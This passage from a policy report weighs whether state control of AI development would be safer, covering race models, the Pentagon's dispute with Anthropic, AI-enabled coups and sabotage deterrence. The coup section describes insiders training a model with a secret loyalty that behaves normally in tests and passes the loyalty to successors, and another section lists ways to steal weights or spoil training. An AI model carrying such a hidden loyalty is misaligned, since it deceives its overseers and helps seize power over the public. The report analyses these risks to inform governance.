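| US stake in Intel | Shareholding, in a chipmaker | Very little | In place |
| US-China Commission's recommendation | National project | Depends on its design | Not adopted |
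| California compute cap | Partial prohibition | Self-improvement research above the cap | Introduced on December 7 |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Licensing and temporary prohibition | Self-improving models; unlicensed training and deployment | Announced in September; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause and permanent prohibition | Advanced AI for a time; superintelligence permanently | Bill in Congress |

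## Would state control make AI development safer?

State control would make AI development safer if governments took fewer risks than companies, or could take precautions that companies cannot. There are five main arguments that state control would be safer, but most of them give stronger support to limited powers, such as licensing or security rules, than to a national project.

### Companies do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe

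An AI catastrophe would probably ruin the company that caused it, so its owners have some reason to be careful. But it would harm rivals, customers and everyone else too, and the company has little financial reason to consider those losses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a national project would have to consider them, whereas shareholders, competitors and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly.

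The economist Li Gan modelled how much this matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three identical developers during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time, so an extra month of delay usually lowers the total risk. If V is the size of that reduction, a developer acting alone accepts the delay only if

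V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which is how much a company loses by getting its money a month later. κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. If a single rule bound all the developers, the delay would be worthwhile for them as a group whenever V ≥ r.

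Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The threshold is then about 8.3% for a developer acting alone and 0.25% for the group. About 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each developer counts only a third of the risk it adds, and the other 7.5 come from competition for the market. When the developers race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate, so the comparison between the two cases is more informative than the figures themselves.

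On these numbers, competition seems to matter much more than the uncounted harm, but this depends on which problem you fix first. If competition disappeared and each developer still counted only a third of the risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If competition continued and each developer counted all the risk it added, it would fall to 33%. The two problems multiply each other, so fixing either one helps a lot. Gan leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would strengthen the case for delay, and customers' gains from better AI, which would weaken it.

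Governments can also make companies pay for risk without controlling them, for example through taxes or liability for harm. This works well enough for ordinary accidents but badly for the worst ones, because a court cannot collect more than a company is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe no court might be left to hear the case. This problem supports rules that apply before any harm happens more than it supports state ownership, since a national government has little reason to count harm to foreigners.

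### Competition rewards cutting safety

The best-known model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has four variables:

- n is the number of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, which falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
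- e is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed; at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its skill c minus its level of precaution s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. When μ is large, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

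Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and has now made that win riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

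For example, with four teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1 / (0.5 × 4) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a fifth team raises it to 60%. With four teams and an enmity of 1, it is 75%.

Information also changes the result. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three situations, with μ = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
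|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In this model, development is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks to try to win. In that case, adding teams can reduce the overall risk if μ is high, because a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

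Some experimental evidence supports the idea that racing makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But competition can also reward safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that companies may inspect one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products because customers want them. Customer demand has this effect only if customers can tell which products are safer.

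Companies might also slow down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the firms get too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would end both their profits. They race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety research does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example where the rival races regardless, a leader that slows until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that keeps racing.

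Gan is more pessimistic, and finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The results differ mainly because developers in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole race, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. Real companies can change speed during the race, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, but there are more than two of them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. They may all be sincere and still keep racing, because each needs to expect the others to slow down before doing so himself. A government could help by giving each of them good reason to expect that.

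A state could also make companies disclose what they have built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which knowing that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut corners. But teams in that model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what rivals do later. When firms can respond, as real developers can, the same knowledge also helps them catch cheating, so disclosure probably helps more than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

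### Would merging the companies end the race?

Merging companies into one state programme would reduce the number of developers. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, if each developer keeps the same compute. But if other countries have programmes too, a merger also changes who is racing against whom.

In the older race model, when teams know nothing about capabilities, only the product of the number of teams and their enmity matters. Suppose four companies with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two national programmes with an enmity of 1, meaning that each government considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. The product stays at 2, so the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If everyone's capabilities are public, the merger raises the chance from 61% to 67%.

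States are probably more hostile to each other than companies are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival's AI improves, even if its own AI gets no worse.

Merging could still help if pooling American compute put the programme far enough ahead to take more precautions. Forethought thinks this might happen, but also that China might merge its own projects in response, or that bureaucracy and reduced innovation might slow the American programme. It also expects some racing between teams inside a single programme. A merger would therefore reduce racing at home, though perhaps by less than it first appears, since ordinary regulation could achieve some of the same reduction without one. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with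 China. Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Sharing the winnings is a less drastic way to reduce enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, considered a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner of the four-team race gave half its winnings to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits. Effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and if no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, every team would choose complete safety. But a company with such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

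### Only a state can keep out other states' spies

A company's precautions with its own model do little good if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them. Governments have counterintelligence agencies, classified networks and long experience of protecting weapons research.

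A single state programme would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with. But a thief who broke in would get everything, so the programme would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large programme might have more weak points than several small ones, because it would employ more people in more buildings. Forethought concludes that a merger would make theft harder in general but might not make theft by China less likely, since China has the resources and the motive to try harder.

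This is the best of the five arguments for some state involvement, because governments have a capability that the companies lack. It doesn't require state ownership, since a government could protect several private developers or make strong security a condition of a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between allied governments and companies, and predicts that it would be more secure than a company but less secure than a national project.

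### Only a state can order everyone to stop

A company can pause its own research, but it cannot make its competitors do the same. In 2024, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly.

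The companies could agree to stop together, but some of them fear that competition regulators would treat this as collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that governments create specific ways for developers to cooperate on safety. That would remove the legal obstacle, though companies would still have a reason to cheat.

Even a fairly short delay might be valuable. In Gan's model, a shared rule that postponed the finish by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. This assumes that safety research continues during the delay. Without that research, going slower increases the risk because the world is exposed to dangerous models for longer.

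A state that can stop developers also can't necessarily make them safer. The White House Accord, for example, asks for audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. In the model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but developers would respond by racing faster, which would undo part of the benefit.

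A state can usually enforce its orders only within its borders. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of them could compete with today's frontier developers, so a halt in one leading country would still slow the frontier for a while. The length of the slowdown would depend on the size of that country's lead and on its government's willingness to lose it. Forethought warns that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China might find it especially difficult to stop when it mattered.

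### A technology this powerful should answer to voters

A few executives now make decisions that could affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that public ownership could fix this. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, which has not happened.

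Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Public laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, much as national laboratories do research on nuclear power. Local or regional utilities would run the computers and sell access under strict rules on prices. Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to make AI useful to people rather than try to replace them with artificial general intelligence. They also want limits on training based on its costs and benefits to the public, so the laboratories might be safer simply because they would try to build less dangerous things. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents, though none of these leads the field.

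State control is different from control by voters, however. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the US government withheld its framework for testing frontier models, and voters cannot judge rules they are unable to read. A national project would probably be more secretive still, because it is hard to inform the public while keeping out spies. The democratic argument for state control is therefore strongest for powers that officials use openly, under published rules and with a way to appeal.

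The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to state control of AI because officials could use it to control speech. If the government owned part of a developer, it could influence which questions a model answers and which opinions it expresses. R Street points to Brendan Carr, the chair of the US communications regulator, who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. It prefers many competing models, so that no single authority decides what people can learn from AI.

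### Would governments do it well?

Officials often lack the expertise to judge AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary federal auditors have enough technical knowledge to examine a frontier project, and notes that people who understand both AI and auditing are rare. Hiring machine-learning researchers does not fully solve the problem, because most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

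A state programme could hire the companies' researchers, but they would be free to resign. Schneier and Sanders would pay them civil-service salaries, which might be enough to keep them if the companies had already collapsed, but probably not if private developers were still paying far more.

R Street mainly objects that bureaucracies preserve existing firms and methods. Alfred Kahn, an economist who ran the US agency that regulated airline routes and prices in the late 1970s, observed that regulators come to equate the public's interest with that of the companies they supervise. He concluded that the agency was so beholden to the industry that the only remedy was to abolish it. R Street expects AI companies likewise to seek government favour and use it to keep out competitors.

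The objection that state control would slow AI development and protect existing companies is a serious argument about innovation but a weaker one about safety. If AI is advancing too fast, a bureaucracy that slows it down may be useful. But it could also slow safety research, or keep using an approved test after new models had learned to pass it without being safe. Protecting existing companies could reduce racing by limiting competition, but a protected company has less to fear if its safety work is poor.

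Politics could distort decisions more directly. R Street reports that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI developer might keep a dangerous model running because an important agency or region depended on it. R Street instead suggests broad-based taxes and general regulations, which give officials fewer chances to favour particular companies. Such regulations could still include many of the safety rules that supporters of state control want, though R Street also opposes extensive licensing and review.

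A government may also want speed more than its companies do. In September 2026, when several company heads supported a slowdown, Basu summarized the White House's terms for them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies gave up little by supporting a slowdown, since they kept developing more capable models, but it is hard to argue that this administration would have been more cautious in their place.

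Government policy can change quickly, though. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new testing agreements in May as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation and beating China first. Companies' preferences also change, but a national project would make the whole country's AI development depend on a single government's current view.

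Fear of a rival can lead a state to take much greater risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control rather than fall behind. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere, and that several of its scientists later blamed their haste largely on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

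### What a state programme would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should run a single project to build artificial general intelligence. The question is what would make such a project less dangerous, and the answer draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The project should keep assessing how difficult it is to control AI smarter than people, plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds, and remain willing to give up on building the technology quickly. The report proposes seven safety features:

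- **Fast reporting.** Technical teams would report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one US agencies built for intelligence emergencies, which cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Staff could also dissent anonymously and get a formal answer.
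- **Power to pause.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order an immediate halt.
- **A board with binding authority.** Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to approve or block major training runs and internal uses of a model.
- **Separate auditors and risk assessors.** Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether those rules worked. A different team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
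- **An independent intelligence division.** It would track rival countries' progress and plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. Keeping it apart from the builders would reduce the temptation to exaggerate a rival's progress.
- **Research on verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
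- **Limits on automated research.** The project would decide how much authority to give AI systems and cap how much they could speed up its work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to oversee it.

The board would have to vote before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using it internally and before giving it new powers, such as access to more computers. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

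Nuclear regulators already make a similar demand of reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for an AI system much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

A government that had started the project to win a race would find it difficult to stop. A single project does have one advantage, since it can set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a domestic competitor will ignore it. But the law could also require private developers to adopt most of the other safeguards, including staff power to halt training, independent auditors and safety cases.

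## What dangers could state control create?

A national project could be dangerous even if it kept its AI under perfect control. The people in charge could use the AI against their own country's institutions, and rival governments might fear the project enough to attack it or rush to build their own AI. Milder forms of state control carry smaller versions of both risks.

### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

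Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do these people's jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

The Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy.

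A head of state could stage a coup fairly openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Each replacement might look sensible, because the AI would be faster and cheaper. But a human army contains thousands of people who might refuse to fire on a crowd or arrest a judge, whereas a million copies of one model would probably all act the same way. The head of state wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because coups have often succeeded with a small part of the armed forces while the rest stood aside.

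Someone inside an AI project could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them while behaving normally in tests. The model could then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, perhaps until later models with the same loyalty ran military systems. Recursive self-improvement would make this easier, because fewer people would look closely at how each new generation learned to behave.

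Even without tampering with a model, a project's leaders could keep the best version to themselves. They could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, hack their opponents' computers or sway public opinion until they were strong enough to take over. The faster AI improved, the further their model would be ahead of everyone else's.

A national project would make all of this easier. The same leaders would control the strongest AI and the armed forces, official secrecy would hide what they did, and nobody else in the country would have AI good enough to catch them.

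Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, including rules that stop their models from helping with a coup. They also recommend that projects audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no one has exclusive access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These safeguards need to be ready before AI can help much with a coup, because whoever is in a position to stage one could by then block them.

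Some of the safeguards are harder to put in place than they sound. A military AI that refuses illegal orders must recognize them, often quickly and without hearing both sides. A leader who controls the training could also remove the refusals, and armed forces may not want to buy a system that can refuse orders.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for trying to limit how it could use AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief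 executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and the company believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on civilian work. The formal designation came on March 3. The next day a senior Pentagon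 official still negotiating a contract with Amodei wrote that the two sides were "very close".

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and Lin found no good reason to think Anthropic would. The company could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

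A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation used a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

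The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted and whether it could punish the company before hearing its defence.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s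 Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that an army cannot plan around software whose supplier might object to lawful operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, complained that Lin gave too little weight to that uncertainty. However, the uncertainty is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, and does not justify forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

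For now, an American AI company can refuse the government's terms, but it may lose a lot of money by doing so. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably apply the same supply-risk label to any AI supplier that refused its terms, because all of these suppliers shape their models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority also stressed that AI is unpredictable, a concern that applies equally to Anthropic's competitors.

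Anthropic's restrictions would have done little to stop a coup. They existed only in a contract, which people planning a coup would be unlikely to obey, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use. A model trained to refuse would be a better obstacle, but the appeals court treated the developer's influence over training as the source of the danger. If the government owned the developer, there would be no outside company to refuse or sue.

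### Private control also concentrates power

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said elected leaders rather than technology executives should decide what the armed forces do. The accusation was exaggerated, but the principle is sound. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup, and a developer could create a secret loyalty in a model more easily than a general could, because the developer trains it.

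A company is also weaker than a government because it has no army or police, it needs other companies' chips and electricity, and officials can search its offices. To take power, it would have to overcome the state, while a head of state already commands much of it. That difference would shrink if the company's models ran the armed forces.

The danger seems greatest when the people who control the strongest AI also control the army. This is a reason to keep several developers, which governments can inspect and restrain but do not run. It is also a reason for outside auditors to look for secret loyalties as well as accidental faults, in both public and private projects.

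### The case for a democratic lead

Many supporters of a national project accept that it would concentrate power but think an authoritarian government with superintelligence would be worse. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies should therefore build it first. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that cooperate.

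Some people think a clear lead would be safer than parity, partly because a leader could slow down and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would give researchers time to solve safety problems at the most dangerous stage. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this view when everyone's capabilities are public. Parity might also not last if AI speeds up AI research, and two equal powers would each have reason to fear the other's next breakthrough.

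A democracy also has elections, courts and a free press, which make abuse of the technology harder to hide and easier to punish. And a rival that is far behind may be more willing to accept limits than one that thinks it can win.

A democratic country's lead in AI improves safety only if the country uses some of its extra time to make AI safer. The argument for seeking such a lead also depends on the country staying democratic once a few of its officials control superintelligence. The country would also have to gain the lead without provoking its rivals into stopping it.

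### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that nobody should start one. They accept those assumptions only for the sake of argument and work out what else would follow.

| Assumption | Why it seems to justify racing | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage | Coming second would be intolerable | Rivals have an equally good reason to stop the leader before it finishes |
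| The advantage arrives suddenly | Nobody could catch up afterwards | Researchers would have little time to learn to control the system |
| Whoever controls the system can defeat any army | A democracy should have it before a dictatorship does | The few people in control could also overpower their own country |
| States are well informed and care most about survival | China will race too | China will notice an American project and treat it as a threat to its survival |

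The assumption of a sudden advantage matters because if AI improved an army gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or intervene once they saw where the project was heading. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by destroying a rival's missiles before the rival could launch them. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this might attack data centres and chip factories while it still could, and hope that the war stayed limited.

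Katzke and Futerman think a US project could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. Second, the project might stay secret, but this would be hard because it would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. The race would then have to be very close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

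Espionage creates a similar problem. China may keep pace with the project if its spies can steal the research, but it has more reason to use force if they can't.

Even if a race is bad for everyone, states may be unable to avoid it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, meaning that each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the table in their paper swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their description of the game.)

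If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are

Hold back: 10p

Race: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better for a state if it is more than about 11% confident (p > 1/9) that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect.

Another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome just as bad. If it wants only to avoid these two outcomes, it will build the system. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance that China builds one is below 10%, so it needs more than 90% confidence in China's restraint. If the dangers of war and of a coup at home raised the total risk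 of racing to 50%, then 50% confidence would be enough.

How much trust is necessary therefore depends mostly on how dangerous leaders think winning would be. If a government expected to win safely, it might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then do better by racing regardless of what its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that this government would be mistaken if it also believed the assumptions in the table, but it could still start a race.

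They also expect work on superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, because it would need the largest data centres. That looks less likely in 2026, when Anthropic uses Claude both to serve customers and to help build its successors. Their argument is still compatible with a milder form of the democratic-lead strategy, in which a country tries to stay ahead in AI generally without rushing towards superintelligence.

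### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also think that a national race would provoke rivals, but they are less hopeful about voluntary restraint. They expect states to sabotage any project that might give a rival dominance. Such a project would endanger every country if it lost control of its AI and put its rivals at its mercy if it kept control, so other states would want to stop it either way. A government that understood this might not attempt such a project.

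They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks could escalate through five levels:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their devices and offices.
2. Agents or hackers steal a model's weights, secretly spoil its training or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power supplies, or delete code.
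4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to large-scale attacks on many data centres, or to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by burying its data centres. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still compromise the facilities.

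For deterrence to hold, each side would have to know what the other would attack and how, so that neither mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments could build their data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They would also have to keep terrorists and reckless governments from acquiring large numbers of chips. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to be temporary and to give states time and a reason to develop better ways of checking on one another.

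The threat of sabotage can deter an AI project only if rivals can detect the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that frontier training is currently fairly visible because it needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If a company improved its algorithms on computers it already owned, rivals might see very little. Deterrence also requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments see and damage the project. Government protection that would stop China from stealing a model would therefore make this kind of deterrence less reliable.

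It is also unclear when a rival should act. AI research becomes automated gradually, as it has at Anthropic, so there is no distinct event like a nuclear launch to respond to. A rival that attacked early might start a war over ordinary commercial research, while one that waited for full automation might act too late. Even if the two sides agreed on a line, neither could easily prove that the other had crossed it.

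Escalation may be the most serious problem. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so each side can keep the peace by doing nothing. MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime and on incomplete evidence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. A state might try to reduce this risk by sabotaging training runs secretly, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. But a government that does not know it was attacked will not be deterred, and one whose training run fails by accident may blame a rival.

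MAIM is more convincing as a prediction than as a plan. Frightened governments might well try sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, which is a strong reason to avoid frightening them. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that a treaty would be ineffective without any threat of force. Katzke and Futerman reply that the danger of a race, and of the war it might cause, could be enough to make states comply.

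### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher compare a national project and a sabotage standoff with two alternatives. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and later use them to halt it until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

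| Scenario | Main attraction | Main drawbacks | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Careful development with international support | Hard to set up; delays benefits | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | One body can impose safeguards | Arms race; breaks international norms | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Fast economic benefits | Companies race; dangerous models spread | High | High | Medium | Medium |
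| Threat of Sabotage | Slower AI with little cooperation | May be unstable or escalate | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that bad values or conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship. By these ratings, a national project is safer than the light-touch approach only in preventing misuse by terrorists and other malicious people. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries without starting a war, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and then avoid an authoritarian takeover.

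The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and MIRI is unusually pessimistic about AI. It thinks that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, probably followed by human extinction. A reader who thinks AI will be easier to control could lower the loss-of-control ratings, which would make the light-touch approach look considerably better. A national project would still have high ratings for war and lock-in, the risks that depend least on MIRI's views about controlling AI.

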